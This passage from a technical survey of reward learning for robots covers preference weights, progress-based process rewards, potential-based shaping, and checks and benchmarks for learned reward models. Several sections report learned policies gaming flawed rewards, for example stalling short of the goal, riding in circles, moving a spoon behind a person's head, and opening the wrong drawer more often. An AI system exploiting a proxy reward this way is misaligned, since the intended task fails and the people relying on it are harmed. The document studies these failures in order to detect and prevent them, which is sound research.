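Success meant a score above 3. Each figure comes from five attempts, so the improvement from 60% to 100% is a change from three successful apple peelings to five. The 95% confidence intervals, 23–88% and 57–100%, overlap. The higher scores also suggest an improvement, but the training relied on one expert's standard, and other people might care more about waste or speed.

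### Someone still has to set the weights

A robot that has learned to recognise gentleness still needs a rule for how much delay to accept for it. Lin and colleagues fix this trade-off in the reward before training, so changing it would mean retraining the reward model and the correction. Torne and colleagues let the user choose once the robot is in use, but the user sets target scores instead of weights. If the user asks for very high speed and very high care, and the robot cannot achieve both, the targets do not determine which to sacrifice.

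A robot could learn the weights from overall comparisons, as the methods for ordinary features do. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) offers three ways to predict a user's weights for a navigation policy that can follow different trade-offs, but it assumes that preferences are linear and do not change.

Some people may want a strict order of priority that no fixed set of weights can guarantee. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that should stay off lawns unless the alternative is a curb it cannot climb. Suppose the curb has a penalty of 100 and each metre of lawn has a penalty of 2. The robot correctly crosses 10 metres of lawn to avoid the curb, but it tries the curb if the lawn is 60 metres wide.

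Their method first adjusts the possible routes so that reducing the lawn penalty barely increases the curb penalty. It then keeps the routes with nearly the lowest curb penalty and picks from those by lawn penalty. In simulated deliveries, it followed the preferences substantially better than tuned weighted sums did. In a manipulation task where the penalties varied less between attempts, a well-tuned weighted sum did just as well. A person still has to choose the order of the penalties and how close to the lowest curb penalty a route must be to be kept.

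### Overlapping qualities

Qualities with different names may partly measure the same thing. In the shorts-folding task, Torne and colleagues used ten qualities, including the quality and wrinkles of each of the three folds. With equal weights, those six would make up 60% of the total and speed only 10%. Splitting speed into "fast" and "efficient" would raise its share even if nobody's priorities had changed. In the toast task, people used 41 labels that fell into six topics.

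Correlations can help find duplicate qualities. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses them to identify attributes of language-model answers that may be redundant. But two different qualities can also be correlated in the data. If every fast delivery so far has also been rough, merging speed and roughness would prevent the robot from learning that someone wants a fast, gentle delivery.

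Overlap also makes a robot harder to adjust. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk with adjustable weights on energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. In one of their two systems, when the software combined the rewards at the start of each update, raising one weight changed each of the other qualities, on average, 63% as much as the intended one. Some of this is unavoidable because the weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. Keeping the qualities separate until later in the calculation reduced the side effects to about 47% but also halved the intended response.

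### The work of labelling

Judging several qualities takes less time per label than collecting overall preferences because the person watches each pair of videos only once. Torne and colleagues found it about 1.85 times as fast per label. At that rate, a pair with five labels still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. The extra time is worthwhile if the qualities matter to the user, but not if most of the labels are duplicates.

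Labeling takes more work when people also label parts of a trajectory. In Lin and colleagues' test of remote control on cucumbers, the average stroke lasted 46 seconds, so labeling thickness twice per second would take 92 labels per stroke. Language-model researchers face a similar problem, because high-quality human labels for separate attributes of an answer remain scarce. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that AI models generated most of the labels in several large datasets of this kind, and that these labels can pass the models' biases on to the reward.

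### Preferences that do not split

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences do not break down into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about size, colour or bounce. If asked to rate each feature, that person could give answers that have little to do with their choice.

In other cases the qualities are real but their values do not add up. Suppose someone values coffee deliveries as follows:

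| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Cup arrives full | 10 | 6 |
| Cup arrives empty | 0 | 0 |

Speed is worth 4 when the cup is full and nothing when it is empty. A weighted sum of separate scores for speed and fullness cannot reproduce this, because it gives speed the same value in both rows. More labels on each quality would not help. The robot needs a combined feature that counts speed only when the cup is full, or a context-adjusted version of speed that does the same. To discover this, it also needs some overall judgments of complete deliveries, because a person asked only which delivery was faster would correctly pick the fast one even if the cup was empty.

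## Learning a reward for each step of a task

A robot can learn from a judgment of a complete delivery whether the result was good, but not which of its movements made it good. The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose a robot has to complete an electric circuit in five stages, including picking up a battery, inserting it and pressing a switch, and it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time. It then completes the whole task in 33% of attempts. The first stage succeeds in 70% of the failed attempts, yet every action in those attempts is labeled a failure. A robot that succeeds at each stage only 20% of the time completes the task about once in 3,000 attempts, so for a long time it has no successes to learn from.

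A process reward gives the robot credit for progress during the task, such as inserting the battery, even if it then misses the switch. Writing these rewards by hand requires expert work for every new task, so researchers have begun training vision-language models to estimate progress from camera images.

### Estimating progress from images

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a progress model on about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and people working with their hands. People marked the frames where one sub-task ended and the next began. Software then placed the same number of points in each sub-task and labelled them in equal steps from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. In a task with four sub-tasks, each one therefore adds 0.25 to the progress label whether it takes 2 seconds or 20, so a short, delicate insertion counts as much as a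 long reach.

The model compares two states. It receives images from before and after a movement, a description of the task, and example images of the start and the finish. It then predicts what the researchers call a hop. Let Φ(s) be the progress of state s (a single number here, not the list of feature totals it stood for earlier). The hop is

forwards: [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] / [1 − Φ(before)]

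backwards: [Φ(after) − Φ(before)] / Φ(before)

Moving from a progress of 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is +50%. Slipping back from 0.8 to 0.6 loses a quarter of the progress so far, so the hop is −25%. This scaling keeps the running estimate between 0 and 1. At a progress of 0.9, adding a predicted gain of 0.2 would give 1.1, which is above the maximum, whereas a hop of +20% gives 0.92.

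Small errors still build up over many hops, so the software averages three estimates: one from the previous state, one from the start of the task and one from the finish. If they are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.64, the result is 0.63. A practising robot also reaches states unlike any in the training videos, where the model's progress estimates may be wrongly high. An optional check therefore compares the estimates from the start and the finish, and gives a new reading almost no weight if they disagree. With the setting from the researchers' simulations, estimates of 0.66 and 0.64 get a confidence of 0.98, while 0.8 and 0.4 get almost zero.

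Each set of images can include a front view and a view from each wrist. The front camera shows the layout of the scene, while the wrist cameras show details that the robot's hand may hide from the front camera, such as whether the gripper is holding a block. The researchers randomly removed some views during training so that the model would still work if a camera was blocked.

They tested it on 180 real attempts at three tasks, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 92.8% correctly with several cameras and 83.9% with one, the same as the general-purpose model GPT-5. VLAC, an earlier reward model for robots, scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing.

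### Results from practice

Tan and colleagues then used the progress estimates to train robots on ten simulated and eight real tasks, including capping a pen and folding a towel. In the table, "attempts" is the number of attempts a robot needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Training | Simulated success | Simulated attempts | Real success | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
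| Reward for success only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Process reward | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation the process reward mainly saved time, while on real robots it also led to a much higher success rate. Tan and colleagues claim that the robots' success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or one hour of practice. By the definition in their table, however, it would have been only about 76% at that point.

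They also stress that a new task requires a single demonstration, which is only for adapting the reward model. The real robots' policies started from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected unsafe actions during practice.

On three of the real tasks, the researchers also changed the objects, layout or background after training. The success rate fell by 8–19% of its original level, compared with 50–60% for behavioural cloning.

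### How a progress reward can cause delay

Adding a progress estimate to the reward at every step is the simplest way to use it, but this can reward a robot for stalling just short of the goal. A robot that waits for 20 steps at a progress of 0.9 earns 18, while one that finishes immediately might earn 1 for success before the task ends.

If the robot is rewarded for the *change* in its progress, it earns nothing for standing still. It also has to lose reward when it slips back, or it could keep repeating the same step for reward, as Knox and Stone's robot did for praise. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a simulated bicycle that earned reward for progress and ended up riding in circles.

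Even with losses included, a reward for change can alter the best policy. Tan and colleagues show that with a discount factor γ, the total over an endless task is

−Φ(s₀) + (1−γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot is therefore still maximising the level of progress, a problem they call the semantic trap. A finished task has the highest level, but waiting can give a higher expected level when trying to finish is risky. Suppose a robot is holding a part above a slot, at a progress of 0.9. A final push succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the part falls out of reach and progress drops to 0. The expected change in progress from pushing is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10. Waiting has a change of 0, so the robot never pushes.

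### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. If r is the original reward, s the state before an action and s′ the state after it, the new reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is called the potential. It can be any function that gives each state a number, and Tan and colleagues use estimated progress. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

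[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, as they did in Guo, Yang and Shi's trust bonus. If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot's actions cannot affect this term, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

In the slot example, a push now earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it succeeds and −0.9 if it fails, an average of −0.1. Waiting forever earns −0.9 in total. Pushing is better by 0.8, the same margin as with a reward for success alone.

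The next table assumes the push always succeeds and uses a discount factor of 0.98, which Tan and colleagues chose for their real robots.

| Reward | Finish now | Wait 20 steps, then finish |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Success plus level of progress while waiting | 1.00 | 15.63 |
| Success plus potential-based shaping | 0.10 | −0.23 |

Shaping lowers both totals by 0.9, so the delay still loses 0.33. It does change when the robot gets feedback. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.09 immediately, and slipping from 0.5 to 0.4 loses 0.11, so the robot can learn from a step without waiting for the end of the task.

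When Tan and colleagues removed this form of shaping on three real tasks, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots reached states that were nearly good enough and stayed there.

### When the guarantee holds

The sum telescopes only if each step subtracts the same potential that the previous step added and uses the same discount factor as the robot's other rewards. The potential normally depends only on the state, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the guarantee also holds for potentials that change with time.

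*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that in tasks that end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can change the best policy because it depends on where the robot finishes. Suppose the robot with the part has time for one last action, and a push has a 40% chance of success. Ignoring the discount, stopping at 0.9 progress earns a bonus of 0.9. Pushing earns 2 if it succeeds (1 for success and 1 for full progress) and 0 if it fails, for an average of 0.8. So the robot stops, even though a reward for success alone would favour pushing.

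Setting the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends removes this bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that designers must do this explicitly when the potential is learned, because training does not guarantee it. Tan and colleagues avoid the issue in their proof by assuming that the task never ends, which is not true of real attempts.

The guarantee covers the best policy, but individual rewards can still look strange. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), a simulated robot fetching coffee gets a positive shaping reward for breaking a decoration. This happens because breaking it ends the task, and all endings must have the same potential, which here is higher than the potential before the end. The best policy still avoids the decoration, but a robot that is still learning might not.

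Shaping also preserves whatever success reward the designer starts with, including a faulty one. Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model gives a slightly loose pen cap a score of 0.96, the best policy under this reward may leave the cap loose. An error in estimated progress halfway through the task is less serious, because it may slow learning but doesn't change the goal.

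### Using preferences to choose among generated rewards

A progress estimate may also miss how well the robot is moving. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, wanted step rewards that took account of clean grasps, smooth motion and safe contact as well. Scoring every step by hand would take too long, and they argue that vision-language models working alone tend to reward superficial progress and overlook failures. Their method combines generated scores with human choices:

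1. One expert watched 100 pairs of recorded attempts and chose the better attempt in each pair.
2. GPT-5.5 scored frames from each attempt between 0 and 100, using a written list of milestones and a list of failures that force the score to 0. It did this 12 times per attempt, with some randomness, which gave 12 candidate reward sequences.
3. Software picked one candidate for each attempt so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible.
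4. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL, learned to reproduce the chosen scores from the images.

GPT-5.5 received the frames in shuffled order, so it could not simply give later frames higher scores. The finished reward model covered all three tasks in the study, and the researchers did not retrain it.

The expert's choices only loosely constrain the rewards. Suppose three candidates give attempt A totals of 40, 55 and 70, three others give attempt B totals of 50, 60 and 65, and the expert prefers A. Four of the nine combinations put A ahead, so all four fit the expert's choice, but they may reward different steps. With 12 candidates for each attempt, there are 144 combinations. The 100 pairs contained about 200 attempts, so few attempts appeared in more than one comparison. The preferences can therefore correct a badly wrong ranking, but most of the detail at each step comes from GPT-5.5 and the written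 instructions.

Chen and colleagues used the rewards to improve Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model that controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid. Outside users can submit training examples for this model but cannot change how it learns from them, so the researchers turned the rewards into labels. They compared each 1.6-second chunk of movement with chunks from other attempts that began in a similar-looking state. They labelled a chunk positive if its reward over the next 1.8 seconds was in the top 30%, and negative otherwise. They trained the model on both kinds, then asked it for positive behaviour. Because they compared chunks with similar starting points, a chunk is not labelled positive merely for starting near the end of the task, and chunks from a failed attempt can still be labelled positive.

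The robot first learned from two hours of demonstrations per task, then made two rounds of 100 attempts per task and was retrained after each round. Success rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate between its hands. For comparison, the researchers trained a version on only the best 30% of whole attempts. It did about as well on the first two tasks but reached only about 84% with the plate, where failures were common and the full method used its chunk labels to learn from them. The full method also improved π0.5, an open model, but its success with the plate rose from 5% to only 30%.

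Both versions used rewards selected with the expert's preferences, so these results do not show how much the 100 comparisons added to what GPT-5.5 could do alone. The researchers also tested the robot on the same 5 to 10 starting layouts per task that it had practised on, so it may succeed less often with new layouts.

### Editing scores to respect preferences

Generated labels can also contradict one another. A model may score one attempt 4 out of 5 and another 3, then rate the second higher when comparing them directly. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in 20% of the pairs in their training data. Their scores reward the progress made over a whole attempt but not its individual steps.

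GPT-5-mini generated the training labels from robot videos. It scored the robot's progress, scored answers to questions about what the videos showed, and made pairwise comparisons of both. The questions were meant to teach the reward model to recognise what is in the scene, so it would not just reward plausible-looking movement. The training set had 181,692 examples, and a separate test set had 7,030 examples with human labels.

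The editing method, POISE, keeps the preferences and changes the scores as little as possible. It arranges the attempts from worst to best according to the comparisons and finds new scores that minimise

Σ (new score − old score)²

subject to the rule that scores never fall along the list. In practice, this means averaging neighbours that are out of order. If the scores from worst to best are 2, 4 and 3, the last two both become 3.5. Rounding to whole numbers gives 2, 4 and 4.

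After editing, no reversals remained, but the best two attempts in this example now have equal scores, so the scores don't express every preference. Wang and colleagues prove that when the preferences match the true order, editing never moves the scores further from the true values overall, before rounding. A wrong preference can make the scores less accurate. If two attempts deserve 2 and 5 and have those scores, but GPT-5-mini prefers the worse one, POISE would change both scores to 4.

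The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares the smaller one with its teacher, with a model trained on unedited labels, and with RoboReward, an earlier reward model trained only to score attempts. All columns are out of 100, and "consistency" measures how often a model's scores agree with its own comparisons.

| Reward model | Overall | Scoring attempts | Comparisons | Consistency |
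|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 68.1 |
| Edited labels, 4 billion | 78.0 | 76.0 | 81.4 | 71.9 |
| Unedited labels, 4 billion | 77.1 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 64.8 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 67.8 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 69.8 | 78.0 | 65.4 | 56.1 |

Most of the lead over RoboReward comes from comparisons, which RoboReward was never trained on. The larger RoboReward was the most accurate model in the table at scoring attempts. A result of 76.0 in the column for scoring attempts means an average error of almost one point on the five-point scale.

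Editing improved consistency by 7 points but the overall result by less than 1. The edited version also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Without that stage, the edited version scored 76.6 overall, slightly below the unedited version.

Wang and colleagues also used their reward model and RoboReward to guide a system that generates videos of robot tasks. Three judges preferred the results from Wang and colleagues' model in about 69% of 68 comparisons. The researchers did not test whether their model helps a physical robot learn.

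### What people supply and what models generate

In all three projects, people do less labelling than the amount of reward data suggests.

| Project | People supply | Models or software generate |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | Sub-task boundaries, demonstrations, corrections during practice | Progress between boundaries, hops, the success signal |
| CLIFT | Demonstrations, 100 comparisons, milestones and failure rules | Candidate scores, the final reward for each step, chunk labels |
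| TrustRoboReward | Repairs to contradictory comparisons, test labels | Training scores and comparisons, edited scores |

The preferences that POISE protects come almost entirely from GPT-5-mini. People corrected its comparisons only where they contradicted each other (for instance, A over B, B over C and C over A), which happened in fewer than 1% of groups. If GPT-5-mini consistently ranks fast attempts above careful ones, those comparisons don't contradict each other, so nobody would correct them.

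None of these methods learns an explicit trade-off weight. Chen and colleagues' expert considered success, smoothness and safety together and gave a single answer, so the trade-off between them is hidden in the reward model, unlike in methods that learn each quality separately. Their failure rules are easier to inspect. If a rule gives every frame with a dropped plate a score of 0, it is clear that no amount of earlier progress makes up for dropping it.

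### Tasks without steady or visible progress

Camera images don't always show how far a task has progressed. Tan and colleagues give the example of scrubbing a test tube, where the third stroke may look just like the eighth. The robot would need to count the strokes or remember earlier images. A single image may also not show whether a hand is grasping an object or letting go. Some signs of progress are easier to feel or hear than to see, such as the force on a part during insertion or the click of a latch. The researchers plan to add video history, touch and sound to their model.

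Labels based on time can also increase when there is no progress. Suppose a task has four sub-tasks, and a demonstrator spends half the time on one of them stopped to think. The labels keep rising, so the pause counts as 12.5% of the task although nothing in the scene has changed. But if the robot were waiting for glue to set, the pause would be real progress, and the images might look just as still.

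Some tasks require a robot to undo progress temporarily. For example, a robot that has misplaced a block must remove it before it can finish the tower. If this lowers estimated progress from 0.6 to 0.4, potential-based shaping gives a negative reward at that step but makes up for it as the robot rebuilds, so removing the block is still part of the best policy. Chen and colleagues' labels are based on only the next 1.8 seconds, so they could mark the removal as negative if the benefit comes later, unless most other attempts from similar states did even worse. Their humanoid did learn to turn a box with its fingers before picking it up, a useful preparatory movement that was not in the demonstrations, but the easier grasp followed soon afterwards.

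## Checking a learned reward before relying on it

A robot maximises its learned reward even where that reward is wrong, so researchers check the reward before relying on it. The easiest check is whether the reward predicts human answers that it was not trained on. A reward that passes the early checks can still fail later ones, which measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones, how much reward the robot loses by planning with the learned weights, how the robot behaves in new states, and how it performs in trials with people.

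### Predicting held-out answers

A reward's accuracy on held-out answers is hard to judge without knowing how consistently people answer. Suppose someone with a health weight of 0.7 and a rationality coefficient of 1 answers questions about buildings with a threat probability of 0.5. They choose protection 62% of the time, so even a robot with the right weight would predict only 62% of their answers correctly. If the robot asked the same question twice, the person would give the same answer 53% of the time. Repeating some questions therefore helps a team estimate what accuracy is realistic.

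Easy questions create the opposite problem. If every building has a threat probability of 0.95, a robot with any health weight above about 0.51 will predict protection every time. It may predict nearly every answer correctly, but those answers barely test its weight.

### Close weights and good decisions

In a simulation, researchers know the true weights w\* and can compare them with the learned weights ŵ. A common measure is cosine similarity, which Wilde and colleagues call alignment:

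cosine similarity = (ŵ·w\*) / (length of ŵ × length of w\*)

The cosine similarity between two lists of weights is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying all the weights in a list by the same positive number changes neither the similarity nor the best policy.

High similarity does not guarantee the same decision. In the search mission, the advice at a threat probability of 0.5 changes at a health weight of about 0.67:

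| Health weights compared | Cosine similarity | Advice at a threat probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.68 | 0.999 | Different |
| 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.94 | The same |

The measure also depends on units. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 for health and 0.3 for time, and the robot learns 0.7 and 0.6. The similarity is 0.95. If someone then measures time in units ten times as long, the true and learned time weights both become ten times as large and the similarity rises to 0.99, even though the robot still weights time twice as heavily as it should.

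Regret, the reward lost by planning with the wrong weights, measures the effect on decisions instead. If ξ(w) is the trajectory the robot would choose with weights w, then

regret = w\*·Φ(ξ(w\*)) − w\*·Φ(ξ(ŵ))

Both terms in the regret use the person's true weights. If the true health weight is 0.68 and the robot uses 0.65, it advises going in unprotected at a threat probability of 0.5. This is worth −3.4 to the person, while protection would have been worth −3.2, so the regret is 0.2. If the true weight is 0.95 and the robot uses 0.70, the regret at the same threat probability is zero. At a threat probability of 0.3, however, the robot advises against protection, and the regret is 2.35.

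A test at a single building can therefore be misleading. If threat probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first robot's average regret is about 0.02 per building and the second's is about 0.67.

A real person's true weights are unknown, but a robot can still calculate the regret between plausible sets of weights. Wilde and colleagues use this regret to choose questions. The robot looks for two likely sets of weights whose best trajectories would each score badly under the other set, then asks the person to compare those trajectories. The answer helps rule out the worst mistakes first.

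### How much risk the weights allow

People can also examine a reward without knowing the true weights, by working out what it implies. Knox and colleagues propose an indifference test for this. It compares a safe option with a gamble that may turn out better or worse, and finds the probability p of winning at which both have the same expected return:

G(safe) = p·G(win) + (1−p)·G(lose)

Here G is the return of a trajectory. For a self-driving car, the safe option is to stay parked, winning is a successful trip, and losing is a crash halfway.

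Suppose a car gets 1 point per metre and loses 5,000 for a collision, and the trip is 1 kilometre long. Staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip 1,000, and a crash halfway 500 − 5,000 = −4,500. The equation is then

0 = 1,000p − 4,500(1−p)

which gives p = 0.82. At that success rate, the car completes 4.5 trips for every crash. Counting the half trip that ends in the crash, it travels 5 kilometres per collision. Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 5 kilometres. Few people would accept that risk, although a penalty of 5,000 looks severe beside 1 point per metre. To require 1 million kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be 1 billion points.

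None of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

One objection is that a very large penalty could stop a car from learning, because an unskilled car would do best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training.

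The test works for learned weights too. With a health weight of 0.7, the search robot's threshold rule allows a 43% chance of injury to avoid one deployment. A person who could not have stated their health weight may still see immediately that 43% is too high.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

All these calculations assume that the reward measures the right things. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. Software generated the preferences from a known true reward, so human error cannot explain the results. The researchers then trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true ones.

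| Task | Held-out preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Most of the training trajectories approached from the front, and the network learned to penalise the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Both penalties are 20 when the spoon is 20 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 when it reaches the mouth. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is again 20, but the signed difference is −20, which counts as a bonus. The robot could therefore get a higher reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head than by feeding them.

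This is a spurious feature, a measurement that correlates with good behaviour in the training data but does not make the behaviour good. Held-out comparisons from the same data do not expose it, because the spoon is nearly always in front there too. The problem appears when the robot plans, because it searches for whatever scores highest, including states that the data barely covers.

Tien and colleagues also ruled out poor training of the policy as the cause. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave an average return of 277 to the policy trained on it, but only 124 to the much better policy trained on the true reward. Researchers can make the same comparison whenever they have a few good demonstrations. If the learned reward scores the robot's bad behaviour above the demonstrations, more training on that reward will not help.

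In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it quickly. The network's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which the true reward did not directly depend on. Removing these inputs drastically improved the robot's performance but only slightly raised the network's accuracy on held-out preferences.

Knox and colleagues describe a way to confirm a suspected loophole. The researcher takes a trajectory with the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. For example, if stopping the spoon at the mouth lowers the return, the reward encourages the robot to move the spoon past it.

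### Training that makes the wrong action more common

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but makes the true outcome worse. The learned reward can also rise without any real success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model judging success. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. To fix this, the researchers test the model's instruction on a few demonstrations cut off at different points, and rewrite it until the model reports fewer false successes.

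This kind of problem can occur even when the success rate rises, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack*. They told a robot arm to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the chance of success from camera images. Training in simulation made the robot open the middle drawer more often, but it also made the robot open the upper drawer by mistake more often. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each row of the table.

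| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record of the drawers | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

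Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for a policy that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens optimisation. The average Robometer scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt had the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would become less common. Wrong-drawer failures only need to score above the average attempt to become more common, even if they score below successes.

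If they do score higher than successes, stronger optimisation can also reduce success. This happened in both runs of one version of the drawer training, where the robot learned to choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered its movements.

The formula suggests a check to run before training. A person or a simulator labels several hundred attempts by the starting policy, and the reward model scores them. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, it correctly identified the only one in which the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the share of attempts with that failure from 20% to 69%. The check needs 120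 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, it only detects failures that someone has thought to label. Labeling attempts that use the wrong drawer, for example, would not reveal that the robot had learned to slam the right one.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for robots that train in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns the objects that the instruction doesn't mention to their original places, creates new images and has Robometer score them, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the middle drawer in 18% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 11%.

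### Benchmarks for reward models

A team choosing a ready-made reward model will probably start with a benchmark, a standard set of test cases with known answers. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRewardBench, built from 2,831 recorded episodes of 14 kinds of real robot. Each episode has an instruction and a human-verified progress label from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A model's score is its mean absolute error, the average distance between its predictions and the labels. The best of the 22 models tested, the researchers' own RoboReward 8B, had an error of 0.665, and the worst had 1.607.

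Lee and colleagues also tested whether reward models with lower error produce better robot policies. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policy trained on it. They then trained a real arm on two tasks, using different sources of reward, and measured success over 20 attempts.

| Source of reward | Benchmark error | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
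|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model led to better robot performance on both tasks, so the benchmark is useful for discarding poor reward models. However, two models and two tasks are too few to show how well it predicts performance on a real robot.

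Average error also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Suppose two models each score 80 attempts with an average error of 0.5. One is off by one point on 40 attempts, in no particular pattern. The other is right on 70 attempts but gives a 5 instead of a 1 to ten attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Training the robot on the second model's scores is much more likely to teach it to open the wrong drawer.

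RoboReward 8B ranked first on the benchmark but had this weakness in Luo and colleagues' drawer task. It gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, and training with its rewards raised wrong-drawer failures by about 12 percentage points. The benchmark does include mismatched instructions. Most large robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created many of their failure examples by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting the video short. But no fixed set of recordings can include every failure a robot will discover while maximising a particular reward.

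The wording of the instruction can change the score too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave reward models the same robot videos with several instructions that meant the same thing. With the most heavily reworded instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 61% of the videos a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this for 16% of the videos, although the two models had the same average error, 0.97. When each model had to pick the best of 20 attempts at a task, Gemini's choices had a regret of 1.33 points on the five-point scale, barely better than the 1.40 for picking at random, while Claude's had a regret of 0.58. Rewording an instruction is an easy test that any team can run on its own task.

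### Testing whether a model understands the steps

A model may give the right final score without tracking what happened along the way. *Robo2Process* (2026) tests this with 57,892 questions from 260 manipulation tasks. The questions cover 12 types, such as whether the robot has made contact, whether a step is at its beginning, middle or end, and which of two images came first. Software derived the answers from the robots' records, such as force readings and timestamps, so nobody had to label each question by hand.

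Models without special training did badly on progress. The best identified the stage of a step 34.4% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers then trained two models on most of the questions and tested them on recordings they had kept separate. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were uneven:

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the robot made contact? | 42% | 83% |
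| Is the step at its beginning, middle or end? | 32% | 45% |
| Which of two images came first? | 51% | 51% |
| What is the order of three images? | 18% | 17% |

The model learned to recognise contact but still could not identify the order of two images, which is necessary for distinguishing progress from its reversal.

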